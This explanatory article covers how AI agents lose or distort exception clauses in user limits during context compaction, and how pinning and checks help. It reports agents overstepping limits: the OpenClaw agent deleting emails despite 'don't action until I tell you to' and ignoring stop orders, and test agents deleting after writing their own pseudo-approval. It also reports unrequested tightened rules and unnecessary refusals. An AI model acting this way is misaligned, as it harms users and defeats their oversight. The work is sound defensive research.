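# Keeping exception clauses in stored AI instructions: exact wording, structured rules and automatic checks

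## What is an exception clause, and how does a stored instruction lose it?

An exception clause is the part of a rule that sets out when the rule does not apply. In English it usually begins with "unless", "except", "only if" or "until". People attach such clauses to most of the limits they give an assistant, because few limits hold in every case. They now give the same kind of limits to AI agents. In these programs, a language model reads a request, chooses an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, then reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. An agent rarely works from the user's original words for long. The software around the model shortens and rewrites earlier text to save space, and an exception clause is easy to drop because it is often only a few words at the end of a sentence.

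Suppose a user gives an email assistant this rule:

> Don't email anyone outside the company unless I've approved the draft. Emails to our landlord about repairs are fine without asking.

A person could easily remember an instruction and its exception for a month, but whether an AI agent still has both after an afternoon's work depends on where the software stored them.

### Where an agent keeps its instructions

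A language model does not retain a conversation between calls, so each time it runs, the software gives it a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it can use, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has read. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can read at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Emails, web pages and program logs all count toward this limit, so a large inbox can fill the window even if the user has typed only three sentences.

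When a session nears the limit, the software makes room by replacing older conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary. This is called compaction. *Compaction*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, describes a typical arrangement. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email and other accounts. A language model condenses the older turns into one entry and leaves the most recent messages unchanged. With a window of a million tokens, routine compaction begins at 750,000. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model receives only the summary and the recent messages, so a rule can remain in the saved transcript without affecting what the agent does next.

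Some of the old text never reaches the summarising model. OpenClaw caps the conversation text for each summary request at 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. When the history is longer than that, the user's older messages share a quarter of the allowance. The software trims each of them to at most 2,000 characters and, if they still do not fit, keeps only a selection spread across the session. An exception clause in a long message can therefore be cut before summarising begins.

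Agents also carry information between sessions in memory files, which are ordinary text files that the software loads into the context window. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a USER.md file for stable preferences and a MEMORY.md file for lasting facts and decisions, both loaded at the start of a session, along with dated daily notes. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar scheme in which the user writes a file named CLAUDE.md and the model keeps its own notes in a separate MEMORY.md. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, so that file stays whole. It does not do this for an instruction that the user gave only in conversation, so compaction may not preserve that instruction in full.

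Memory files have size limits too. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, and OpenClaw truncates the copy it loads when the file exceeds its limit.

The more serious problem with memory files arises when the model writes them. If it paraphrases a rule into MEMORY.md and leaves out the exception, the file will keep the rule without it. When a note affects later actions, OpenClaw advises recording not only the fact but also when it applies, when it expires or what unlocks the action, and what the agent should avoid doing. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy". The model reads the note as additional text, and the file itself cannot stop an email from being sent.

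### The parts of the running rule

The two sentences of the email rule contain five parts.

| Part | Words in the rule | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "email" | The rule covers sending email, and has no bearing on reading or drafting it |
| Object | "anyone outside the company" | Colleagues fall outside the rule |
| Prohibition | "Don't" | The default is that the agent may not send |
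| Approval exception | "unless I've approved the draft" | The ban lifts for a text that this user has approved |
| Landlord exception | "Emails to our landlord about repairs are fine without asking" | The ban lifts for one recipient on one subject |

Both exceptions are narrow. The approval exception depends on who approved ("I") and what they approved ("the draft"), so a general remark that the agent may write to suppliers does not meet it. The landlord exception applies only to messages that are both addressed to the landlord and about repairs, so it does not cover a message to the landlord about the rent or a message to a plumber about repairs.

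To compare versions of the rule exactly, let *X* be the set of all emails to people outside the company, *A* the emails in *X* whose drafts the user has approved, and *L* the emails in *X* that go to the landlord and concern repairs. The rule permits every email in *A* or *L* (the union, *A* ∪ *L*) and forbids the rest of *X*. Let *P* be the set of emails in *X* that a stored version of the rule permits. The stored version is loosened if *P* contains an email that the original forbade, and tightened if *P* leaves out an email that the original allowed, and one careless paraphrase can do both.

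### Four ways the rule can change

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens to trusted rules when agent software assembles the text that a model reads just before it acts. The paper requires each rule to be present, sound and correctly bound in that text, and it defines three corresponding categories of failure. In eviction, the rule is no longer in the text. In semantic weakening, a rule remains but permits more than the original did. In misbinding, the wording remains but applies to something different.

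Santos-Grueiro counts rules that end up stricter than the originals separately, and treats them as a loss of usefulness rather than a security failure. That case brings the number of ways the email rule can go wrong to four.

| Stored version | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the rule | The whole rule vanished (eviction) | Loosened: no outside email needs approval |
| "Don't email anyone outside the company." | Both exceptions vanished | Tightened: the ban now covers approved drafts and repair requests |
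| "Don't email anyone outside the company unless I've approved the draft. Emails to our landlord are fine." | An exception widened (semantic weakening) | Loosened: the agent may write to the landlord about ending the lease |
| "Don't email our landlord unless I've approved the draft." | The ban moved to another object (misbinding) | Both: customers lose their protection, and repair requests now need approval |

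The paper's terms for the two directions come from logic. A stored rule is sound if it permits nothing that the source forbids, so a loosened rule is unsound. It is complete if it adds no restriction that the source lacks, so a tightened rule is incomplete.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates unsoundness with an agent that looks after a software project. The user's rule is "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" (artifacts are files the project has produced), and the summary turns it into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". The summary still sounds cautious, but it replaces a test that has a yes-or-no result with the model's judgement. If verification Z fails and the model judges the disk too full, the summary allows a deletion that the original ruled out. The email rule could become unsound in the same way if it were shortened to "Check with the user before sending sensitive emails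 outside the company". Many readers would accept that as a fair summary, but it lets the agent send any outside email that the model does not consider sensitive. Dropping one word can make a rule unsound, even though a free paraphrase can be sound, so closeness of wording is a poor guide to soundness.

Misbinding is harder to spot, because the visible text may be correct word for word. Santos-Grueiro says a rule should stay tied to the actor, the action, the object, the condition and the evidence that the condition holds. Suppose the user approves a draft to a supplier on Monday, and the summary of Monday's work records that "the user approved the draft". On Tuesday the agent writes a different draft, to a customer. The approval exception is intact, but the recorded approval now seems to apply to the customer draft. The paper has less experimental support for misbinding than for eviction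 and weakening, which both appeared when Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent sessions under tight space limits.

### Which way a lost exception moves the rule

An exception to a ban allows something the ban would otherwise forbid, so removing the exception makes the rule stricter. For example, if the email rule loses its whole second sentence, the agent must ask before reporting a leaking pipe.

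An exception to a permission forbids something, so removing the exception permits it. For example, if the instruction "You can answer the landlord's emails yourself, except when he asks for money" loses its last six words, the agent may agree to a rent increase.

The rule in the running example contains both structures. Its first sentence is a ban with an exception. Its second sentence, taken alone, is a permission limited by the words "about repairs". A summary that drops the whole second sentence makes the rule stricter, but one that drops only "about repairs" makes it looser, so a summary that keeps more of the original can be more dangerous.

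Two equivalent phrasings of a limit can have different effects once the condition is lost. *Ghost in the Context* words its example as "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds" in one place and uses "only if" in another. Both set the same limit. Cutting the condition from the first leaves "do not delete release artifacts", which is too strict, but cutting it from the second leaves "delete artifacts", with no safeguard. A user who expects an instruction to be summarised several times therefore has some reason to state the limit as a ban.

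The two kinds of error also differ in how soon anyone notices. An agent with a tightened rule stops and asks a question the user has already answered. This is irritating, but the user can then repeat the exception. The error can still do harm if the pipe bursts on a Saturday and the request waits for approval until Monday. An agent with a loosened rule may give no sign of trouble until it has sent the email. It may also never send a bad one, because losing the rule allows a forbidden action but doesn't cause it. Retention (whether the rule is still in the text) is therefore different from compliance (whether the system's behaviour obeys the rule).

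### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described the best-known case of a conditional limit failing in an agent in a series of posts on X. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in some of her other accounts when she pointed it at one more inbox. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The words "until I tell you to" are an exception clause because they state when the ban on acting would end.

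The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog, describes screenshots in which she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on and sent three orders to stop over the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note proposing to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. By the time Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

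Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". She had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. If she was right about compaction, this was eviction, which would also explain why the problem didn't appear earlier, because a small inbox may never fill the context window.

That explanation remains Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her with the words "Yue said". She was not certain of the whole story. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she said she might have missed something. The loss of an old instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after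 the orders to stop, which were the newest messages in the conversation. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied "Yes, I remember", but this is weak evidence against her account because her question had just repeated the instruction.

The agent's next action was a second example of a rule changing in storage. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* prints the agent's full reply, in which it said it had already written a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The rule also barred autonomous bulk operations on "email, messages, calendar, or anything external".

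Yue had restricted one inbox during one cleanup, but the new rule covers every account and service the agent can access and has no end date. Read literally, it would also delay the archiving she had asked for in her other accounts. This is a tightened rule, which she may well have wanted after that afternoon but had not asked for. The note could also lead to a loosening, because its ban on autonomous work mentions only bulk operations. If a later rewrite kept that sentence and dropped the one before it, the agent could delete emails one at a time without asking, which Yue's original words forbade.

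Developers have three remedies for such losses. Pinning keeps a rule's exact words outside the material to be summarised and puts them back after each compaction. Structured records store the exception in its own field of a fixed form, while policy code makes it a condition that software evaluates before the agent acts. Automatic checking compares the stored rule with the user's original words and flags a version that permits or forbids something different.

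## What does keeping the exact words outside the summary protect?

Pinning protects a rule's wording from the model that writes the summary. A simpler approach, which some agents use, is to ask that model to keep the user's limits. For example, Pi's summary prompt, reproduced in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), calls for a section on constraints and preferences.

Asking a model to keep rules in its summary does not work reliably. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks whose opening message set three rules against cheating: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each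 later summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule did not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements and limits. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what the agent should not do or touch. They attribute this to the model selecting what is needed to continue the task when it writes a summary, since it can usually continue without a prohibition. None of the five compaction methods they compared was pinning.

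### How pinning works

Applied to the email rule, pinning has four steps.

1. Copy the rule. The software saves both sentences, character for character, in a store outside the conversation. It must first work out which of the user's sentences are rules.
2. Exempt the copy from compaction. When the session nears its limit, the software sends the older conversation to the summarising model, which has no way to change the stored copy.
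3. Put the words back. The software builds the new context from the stored rules, the summary and the most recent messages.
4. Check that the rule is there. Before the agent acts, the software searches the new text for the stored sentences. If any words are missing, it restores them or stops.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a broader check for the last step, in which the text after compaction must still entail each pinned rule, meaning it guarantees that the rule still applies. For an exact copy, a plain text search is enough. It would catch the loss of the words "about repairs", which a person skimming a summary could easily miss.

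Copying the exact words keeps paraphrase from loosening or tightening the stored rule. The rule still permits exactly the emails in *A* ∪ *L* (the approved drafts and the landlord repair messages), as long as its words still refer to the same people and things. The summary may still contain its own paraphrase, such as "check before sending sensitive emails". The agent then reads two versions of the rule, so the developer has to make clear that the pinned one takes precedence.

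Saving the whole conversation to a file is a weaker measure than pinning. In one of the five methods Salle and colleagues tried, the summary gave the file's location and the agent could open the file. But an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Pinning keeps the rule's wording in the model's context, so the agent doesn't have to look for it.

### The Governance Decay experiment

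Chen begins with an office assistant that must never send email outside the company's domain, a rule close to the running example. When a user asks it to forward a contract to an outside lawyer, the assistant refuses. A few thousand tokens later, the software compacts the conversation, and the summary omits the rule. The user asks again, and the assistant sends the contract.

To measure how often this happens, Chen built nine tasks with the same structure. Each session opens with a rule, continues with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ends with a request that the agent would normally fulfil by breaking the rule. The agent must respond with a single tool call. Software checks that call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient at an outside address, so no second model has to judge the outcome.

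Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted every task three times under each condition, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Some episodes tested deliberate attacks. The four conditions without an attack produced these results, each from 189 episodes.

| Condition | Violations |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the rule | 47% |
| The rule was visible in the full conversation | 0% |
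| The software had compacted the conversation | 30% |
| The software had compacted the conversation and put the pinned rule back | 0% |

Rates varied widely around the 30% average. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never received the rule (37%). Chen attributes this to the summary presenting the pending task as normal business and leaving out the reason to refuse.

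A test on GLM-5.1 separates the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long session. When the rule was visible in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, the model never broke it. When Chen gave the model a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen restored the rule to that summary, it never did. GLM-5.1's good result in the main run also depended on its own summaries. On the five tasks with organisation-specific rules, it broke the rules 7% of the time after reading its own summary and 53% of the time after reading one by DeepSeek.

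Pinning produced no violations because it keeps the rule visible, and these models obeyed these rules whenever they could see them. A second run, with five of the models and six attempts at each task instead of three, also found no violations with pinning, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate was 1.4%. These results are weak evidence of how well pinning would work for a rule that models sometimes misapply even when they can see it.

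The 30% is not an estimate for everyday use, because Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length. At 300 words, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of episodes, while at 15 words only 23% kept it and violations rose to 28%. Chen also ended every session with a request for the forbidden action, which many real sessions never contain. But a long session may go through compaction many times, and in a separate test violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

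Pinning uses few tokens by comparison. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. The email rule has 21 words and would probably take fewer. The number of pinned tokens grows with the number of rules, but not with the length of the conversation. In another test, Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones and still found no violations.

### Which of the tested rules had exceptions?

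None of Chen's nine tasks tests an exception clause. The increases below are in percentage points, from the full conversation to the compacted one.

| What the rule forbade | Form | Increase in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email in a language other than English | Plain ban | 67 |
| Emailing outside the company's domain | Plain ban | 62 |
| Sending status reports by email | Plain ban | 43 |
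| Purchases above $100 | Threshold | 43 |
| Running database commands outside one region | Fixed region | 33 |
| Deleting production data | Plain ban | 14 |
| Reading a private access key | Plain ban | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Plain ban | 0 |
| Turning off audit logging | Plain ban | 0 |

Chen calls the purchase rule a spend-approval limit, which suggests that approved purchases are exempt, but the test counted every purchase above $100 as a violation. The email rule is the running example without its two exceptions.

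The first five rules in the table are organisational preferences, and the last four are safety norms that models often follow without instruction. In the main run, compaction raised violations by 50 points for the preferences and by 6 for the norms. A user's own limits are nearly always like the preferences. Training does not teach a model that repair emails to one particular landlord are acceptable, so such a rule depends entirely on the text in the context window.

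Chen also checked whether pinning made agents refuse requests that the rules allowed. Three models received seven such requests, including an email to a colleague, a purchase under the limit and a read-only query on the production database. They completed 99% of 84 attempts with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was merely present in the conversation, where they refused the other 10%. Chen suggests that a separate, explicit rule helps the model tell what is allowed.

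These results don't apply directly to exceptions. The ban doesn't cover any of the allowed requests Chen describes, just as the running rule doesn't cover an email to a colleague. The running rule does cover an email to the landlord about a leaking pipe, which the agent may send only because a second sentence makes an exception. The experiment never required an agent to find and apply such a sentence.

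The anti-cheating rules that Salle and colleagues studied were also plain prohibitions, but they cite a benchmark by Wang and colleagues that included limits such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", which has an exception clause. Limits of that kind survived compaction only about 17% of the time, although the models were mostly smaller ones with published weights. An exact copy would keep both the ban and the "until" clause. Whether the agent would then apply the clause correctly depends on how well it follows rules it can see.

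### Where the rule sits

Software handles some parts of the context window differently from others. Compaction usually leaves the system message, which the developer places ahead of the conversation, unchanged. Chen put the same five organisational rules in four different places and compacted each conversation, using three models.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
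| System message | 0 points |
| User's message | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

A rule in the system message is in effect pinned already, and in a direct comparison it worked as well as pinning, with no violations. But most users cannot edit the system message, so they type their limits into the conversation, which was the worst of the four places to put them.

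The violation rate also depended on the method of compaction. It was 38% when the software kept only the most recent messages, 26% when a model wrote a summary, and zero when the software kept both ends of the conversation. Keeping both ends worked partly because the rule always came at the start, so it would not protect a limit that a user adds halfway through a session. Pinning kept violations at zero under every method.

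The losses also appeared in software that developers use to build agents. With the memory library LangMem's summarising component, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rules in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70%. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then broke it every time.

Santos-Grueiro studied placement differently, by replaying recorded sessions. The recordings came from AutoGen agents on customer-service tasks (1,672 points at which the agent called a model) and from OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, on software repairs (324 points from five sessions). The replay placed a rule either in protected system state or in an early message of the ordinary history, then measured whether the rule was still there as space ran short. The measure of pressure is

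ρ = (tokens of ordinary material competing for space) / (tokens of space available for it)

At ρ = 1 the material fits exactly, and at ρ = 3 there is three times as much as fits. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule remained.

| How the software shortened the history | Where the rule was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% |
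| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeping the first and last messages | Ordinary history | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | Protected state | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% in the summary row at high pressure means the rule survived in a weaker form, not that it disappeared. Two configurations that shortened nothing kept the rule at every pressure level, but only because they went over the space limit.

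These controlled replays applied artificial pressure. The recorded sessions never came close to overflowing, with ρ at most 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro also worked from token counts and did not run a model on the shortened text. The replays therefore measure retention, and we cannot tell from them how often real agents lose rules or what the agents do afterwards.

In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro did run models, and the result looked very different from Chen's. Across 90 runs on five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of the runs. Chen's final requests called for the forbidden action, whereas Santos-Grueiro used neutral ones such as "finish repository maintenance". The tool descriptions in those 90 runs also still contained hints about the policy. Pinning seems to matter most when a later request conflicts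 directly with the rule, for example when the user asks the agent to send the quarterly figures to a client and has forgotten that the draft still needs approval.

### When the pinned rules do not fit

Pinned rules also take up space, and if they don't all fit, the software has to omit some or stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 48 cases of limited space. In 25 of them, software that pinned as many rules as would fit called the model with an incomplete set and gave no warning. Extra space helped only a little. A closely related method that puts back only the rules relevant to the current request also failed in 25 cases, and in 20 with a larger allowance.

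The remedy is to check that the complete set of rules fits before calling the model, and to fail closed if it does not. The software might then split the task, ask for more space, refer it to a person or block actions that affect the outside world. With this check, cases in which the software silently continued with rules missing fell from 25 to 0.

The check did not shorten the rules, so it protected them by stopping the agent's work in the same 25 cases. When the software had to load every rule on file, relevant or not, work stopped in all 48 cases, including 23 in which the relevant rules would have fitted.

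Rules with exceptions need the check more than plain bans do, because a partial set can be misleading. If the software stores "You can answer the landlord's emails yourself" and "except when he asks for money" as separate entries and has room for only the first, the loaded rule allows more than the user did. It is safer to store a rule and its exceptions as one unit, which the software loads whole or not at all.

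### What exact wording cannot settle

A user who says "Don't touch that folder unless I tell you to" relies on an earlier message that named the folder. After compaction, the pinned sentence is intact and the text search in step four succeeds, but the folder's name may be gone, so the agent has to guess which folder the user meant. This problem, called misbinding, also affects "Send it to the usual people", since the list of people was never part of the sentence.

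The email rule has several weak points of this kind. "Our landlord" depends on a name and address that the user may have given only once. "The draft" depends on which text the user was looking at when giving approval. In a team account, it could even become unclear who "I" is.

Santos-Grueiro recommends tying a rule to stable identifiers instead of phrases such as "this repo" or "the previous result". For the email rule, the software could store the landlord's address and the company's domain beside the exact sentences, and attach each approval to the identifier of one draft. It could also pin the messages around the rule, though this would use more tokens and keep some irrelevant text. Exact wording alone prevents some misbinding. In one recorded document-review session that Santos-Grueiro replayed, a rolling summary attached a rule to the wrong object at moderate pressure, while pinning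 preserved the correct binding.

Chen acknowledges that pinning works only for a constraint that the software can extract as a quotable rule, which leaves out anything the user merely implied. A user might never say "don't discuss people's health" but reject three drafts in a row because they mention a colleague's illness. A reasonable assistant would infer a rule from this, but pinning can't store the rule unless somebody writes it down and decides how broadly it applies.

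Pinning also preserves any vagueness in the original. The exact wording doesn't settle whether an email disputing the plumber's bill is "about repairs", but it keeps the ambiguity, whereas a paraphrase may replace it with one reading without the user knowing. Exact copies can also go out of date, so the software needs a way to replace a pinned rule when the user amends it.

### What current products keep

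Some products already keep certain text exact at compaction, but which text varies by product. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* says the summary keeps the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files and code snippets, errors and fixes, pending tasks and current work. The list has no separate entry for limits. The system prompt, the memory file and the project's main CLAUDE.md load again automatically after compaction, so a user can keep the exact wording of the email rule by writing it into the main CLAUDE.md.

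Whether a rule's exact wording survives compaction depends on which file it is in. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain paths, into the message history when it opens a matching file. Anthropic warns that compaction summarises them along with everything else, and advises users to move any rule that must persist to the main file. Claude Code also puts back the text of skills, which are reusable instruction files, but it shortens long ones by keeping only the beginning. An exception in the last paragraph of a long skill could be lost while the rule at the top survived, so Anthropic's advice to put the most important instructions near the top applies to exceptions too.

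Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can shorten a long conversation by summarizing or trimming it. According to the Inspect documentation on compaction, both methods preserve system messages and input messages by default and shorten only the conversation that follows. A limit in the original task therefore keeps its exact wording, but one that arrives later doesn't have this protection. Inspect can also warn the model to save important information to memory files before compaction, but the model then chooses the wording.

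OpenAI goes furthest in keeping the user's own words. Its API has a command that compacts a conversation, and *Compact conversation* describes the output as "a list of all user messages, followed by a single compaction item". Both sentences of the email rule would stay unchanged, even if no one had identified them as a rule.

Keeping user messages word for word can leave the context long. In *Compact a Response with Conversations API*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose conversations consisted mostly of user messages reported that token use kept growing linearly despite compaction. Another drawback is that the agent's half of each exchange becomes unreadable. The user's "yes, that one's fine" stays exact, but the draft it approved was in the agent's message, which is now part of the compaction item. OpenAI describes that item as encrypted, opaque and not meant for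 people to read, so a developer can search the user's messages for a rule but can't search the item to see which draft the user approved.

OpenAI also offers automatic compaction, which runs when a conversation passes a set length. In this mode, according to OpenAI's guide, developers may drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller and faster. Doing so also discards the user's original messages. The model then receives the email rule only in whatever form the encrypted item holds, and the developer cannot check whether "about repairs" is still in it.

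## Does a model follow the exception once the full rule is in front of it?

An agent can have a rule word for word in its context and still break it. For example, an agent that has both sentences of the email rule may still email the landlord about the rent because it misread the second one. Software can check retention by searching the context window for the rule, but checking compliance requires observing what the agent does when the rule applies.

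Pinning a rule keeps it in the model's context. That was enough in Chen's experiment, because the models followed every plain ban that was still in context. When a rule has an exception, the model also has to decide whether the exception applies to the action it is about to take.

### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* recreates Yue's accident under controlled conditions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, and had tools to list, read and delete messages in a mailbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". That instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting emails without approval.

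The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation when it passed 100,000. The researchers ran the agent to that point 20 times. They then resumed from each summary with five different messages, such as "Keep going", which made 100 sessions. None of the messages authorised a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. The researchers then repeated the 100 sessions from the same summaries, adding the user's limit to the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

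The paper's counts for the sessions without the reminder show how retention and compliance can differ.

| | No deletion | Unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The summary kept the limit | 23 sessions | 2 sessions |
| The summary lost the limit | 47 sessions | 28 sessions |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the limit and in 8% of those where the summary had kept it. The 8% is rough because those 25 sessions came from only five summaries. Most sessions where the limit was lost ended without a deletion, so a developer who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have missed most of the losses.

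The 13 failures matter more for pinning because in those sessions the limit was back in the context window and the user had approved nothing. In one, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Both failures involve the exception clause. One agent acted as if its own text met the condition "until I tell you to", and the other asked for approval but didn't wait for the answer. A flat ban on deleting emails has no condition for an agent to wrongly treat as met. This may partly explain why Chen's pinned rules held in every episode and this rule did not.

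The two experiments also differed in how long the agent had to keep following the limit. Chen's agents made one tool call, while the inbox agent kept working until the context passed 100,000 tokens again or the session reached 800 turns. The summary may also have made the agent less likely to follow the restored limit. In the session printed in the paper, the summary had changed the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, so a reminder added there would have contradicted the summary.

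Restoring the words cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. Exact wording therefore helps, but a user who needs a limit to hold every time also needs software outside the model that can block the action. The 13% figure comes from one model and one task, so it is weak evidence of how often other agents would fail.

### Why 90 other runs produced no violations

None of Santos-Grueiro's 90 runs produced a forbidden proposal, which seems to be evidence for the opposite, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. If agents broke a missing or damaged rule in one run out of ten, 20 runs would still show no violations about 12% of the time.

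Santos-Grueiro's tasks also gave the agents less reason to break the rule than the inbox agent had. That agent was already sorting emails for deletion, and the user kept telling it to continue. The neutral requests in Santos-Grueiro's tasks applied no such pressure, and each task had a safe way to finish, such as exporting a document with the secret parts removed or asking for approval. The forbidden tool was available in every run, but an agent that had lost the rule could still work out from hints in the tool descriptions that something was forbidden.

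Supplementary runs in the same paper suggest that the final request affects whether agents break a rule that has been cut. In one group of document-sharing tasks, the rule was "Never reveal secret field Y". No agent revealed the field when the rule was intact. When it was cut, agents revealed the field in 4 of 24 runs after a neutral request and in 7 of 24 after a request that conflicted with the rule. Santos-Grueiro does not treat these runs as proof of cause and effect, but they are consistent with the difference between the two main experiments.

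In the 90 runs of the main test, the agent completed the task safely in 60, produced output in an invalid format in 21, and refused unnecessarily in 9. Counting only forbidden actions would have missed the 9 refusals, where the agent applied the rule too strictly and declined work that the rule allowed.

The supplementary material also shows that models can have the full policy in context and still break it. Three small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, worked through seven office and computing tasks. Pinning kept the policy in the context every time, yet the models proposed a forbidden action in 40% of 84 runs. Cutting off old text usually removed the policy, but the models made fewer forbidden proposals (25%), so the rule may have had very little effect on their choices. Santos-Grueiro warns against combining these runs with the main results. In a similar test with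 the exact policy placed last in the context, six larger commercial models proposed a forbidden action in 14% of 168 runs.

### Two emails to the landlord

Suppose the full email rule is in the context window, word for word, and the agent has written two emails to the landlord. One reads, "The kitchen tap has been dripping since Sunday. Could you send someone?" The other reads, "Could we pay this month's rent on the 5th instead of the 1st?"

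| What the model must decide | The dripping tap | The late rent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient outside the company? | Yes, so the ban applies unless an exception lifts it | Yes, so the ban applies unless an exception lifts it |
| Is the recipient "our landlord"? | Yes, if the address matches | Yes, if the address matches |
| Is the email about repairs? | Yes, although the word "repair" never appears | No |
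| Has the user approved this draft? | It makes no difference | This decides the outcome |
| Correct action | Send it without asking | Send it if the user has approved it, and otherwise ask |
| Likely mistake | Asking anyway (tightened) | Sending it without approval (loosened) |

For the tap, the model has to apply the rule's second sentence over its first. The first sentence already contains an "unless" clause, and a model that treats that clause as the only exception will request approval it does not need.

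The rent email requires an inference because neither sentence of the rule mentions rent. The landlord exception covers only repairs, so the model has to apply the general ban. But it also has to avoid treating every other email to the landlord as forbidden, because the user may approve a draft about rent like any other.

The agent might draft a single email to report the tap and request a lower rent until someone fixes it. The rule does not clearly cover this case, so the agent could ask the user or send only the repair request. A separate problem is that models can apply a rule too literally when the user would obviously have wanted an exception but never stated one.

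### How often models apply conditions correctly

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow the kind of instructions that real agents receive. It used 707 test instructions, built from the prompts of 50 agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Some constraints always applied, while others applied only under a condition, as in "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper".

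All 15 models met a smaller share of the conditional constraints (24% to 42%) than of the plainly stated ones (46% to 60%). OpenAI's o1-mini, which had the best overall score, fell from 60% to 38%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudges the condition or because it can't do what the constraint requires. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four of the models had failed, removed the conditions so that the constraints always applied, and tested the models again. The models now succeeded in more than 30% of the cases, and Qi and colleagues attributed the original failures in those cases to the condition. In the rest, the models failed even without a condition, so much of the gap between the two kinds of constraint must have some other cause.

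The benchmark can detect when a model loosens a conditional rule, but not when it tightens one. In the benchmark's format, the email rule might read, "If an outside email is not a repair request to the landlord, get the user's approval first." The rent email meets that condition, so sending it without approval would count as a failure. The tap email does not meet it, and the benchmark scores only constraints whose conditions are met, so asking for approval anyway would not affect the score.

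About a quarter of the instructions also contained what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints, which govern other constraints. The landlord sentence in the email rule is similar, because it states when the approval requirement does not apply. Models generally did worst on meta constraints that told them to follow one particular constraint out of several. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the two instructions as conflicting. An exception could cause the same problem, since "don't email" and "emails are fine" contradict each other if the model misses the words that limit the second.

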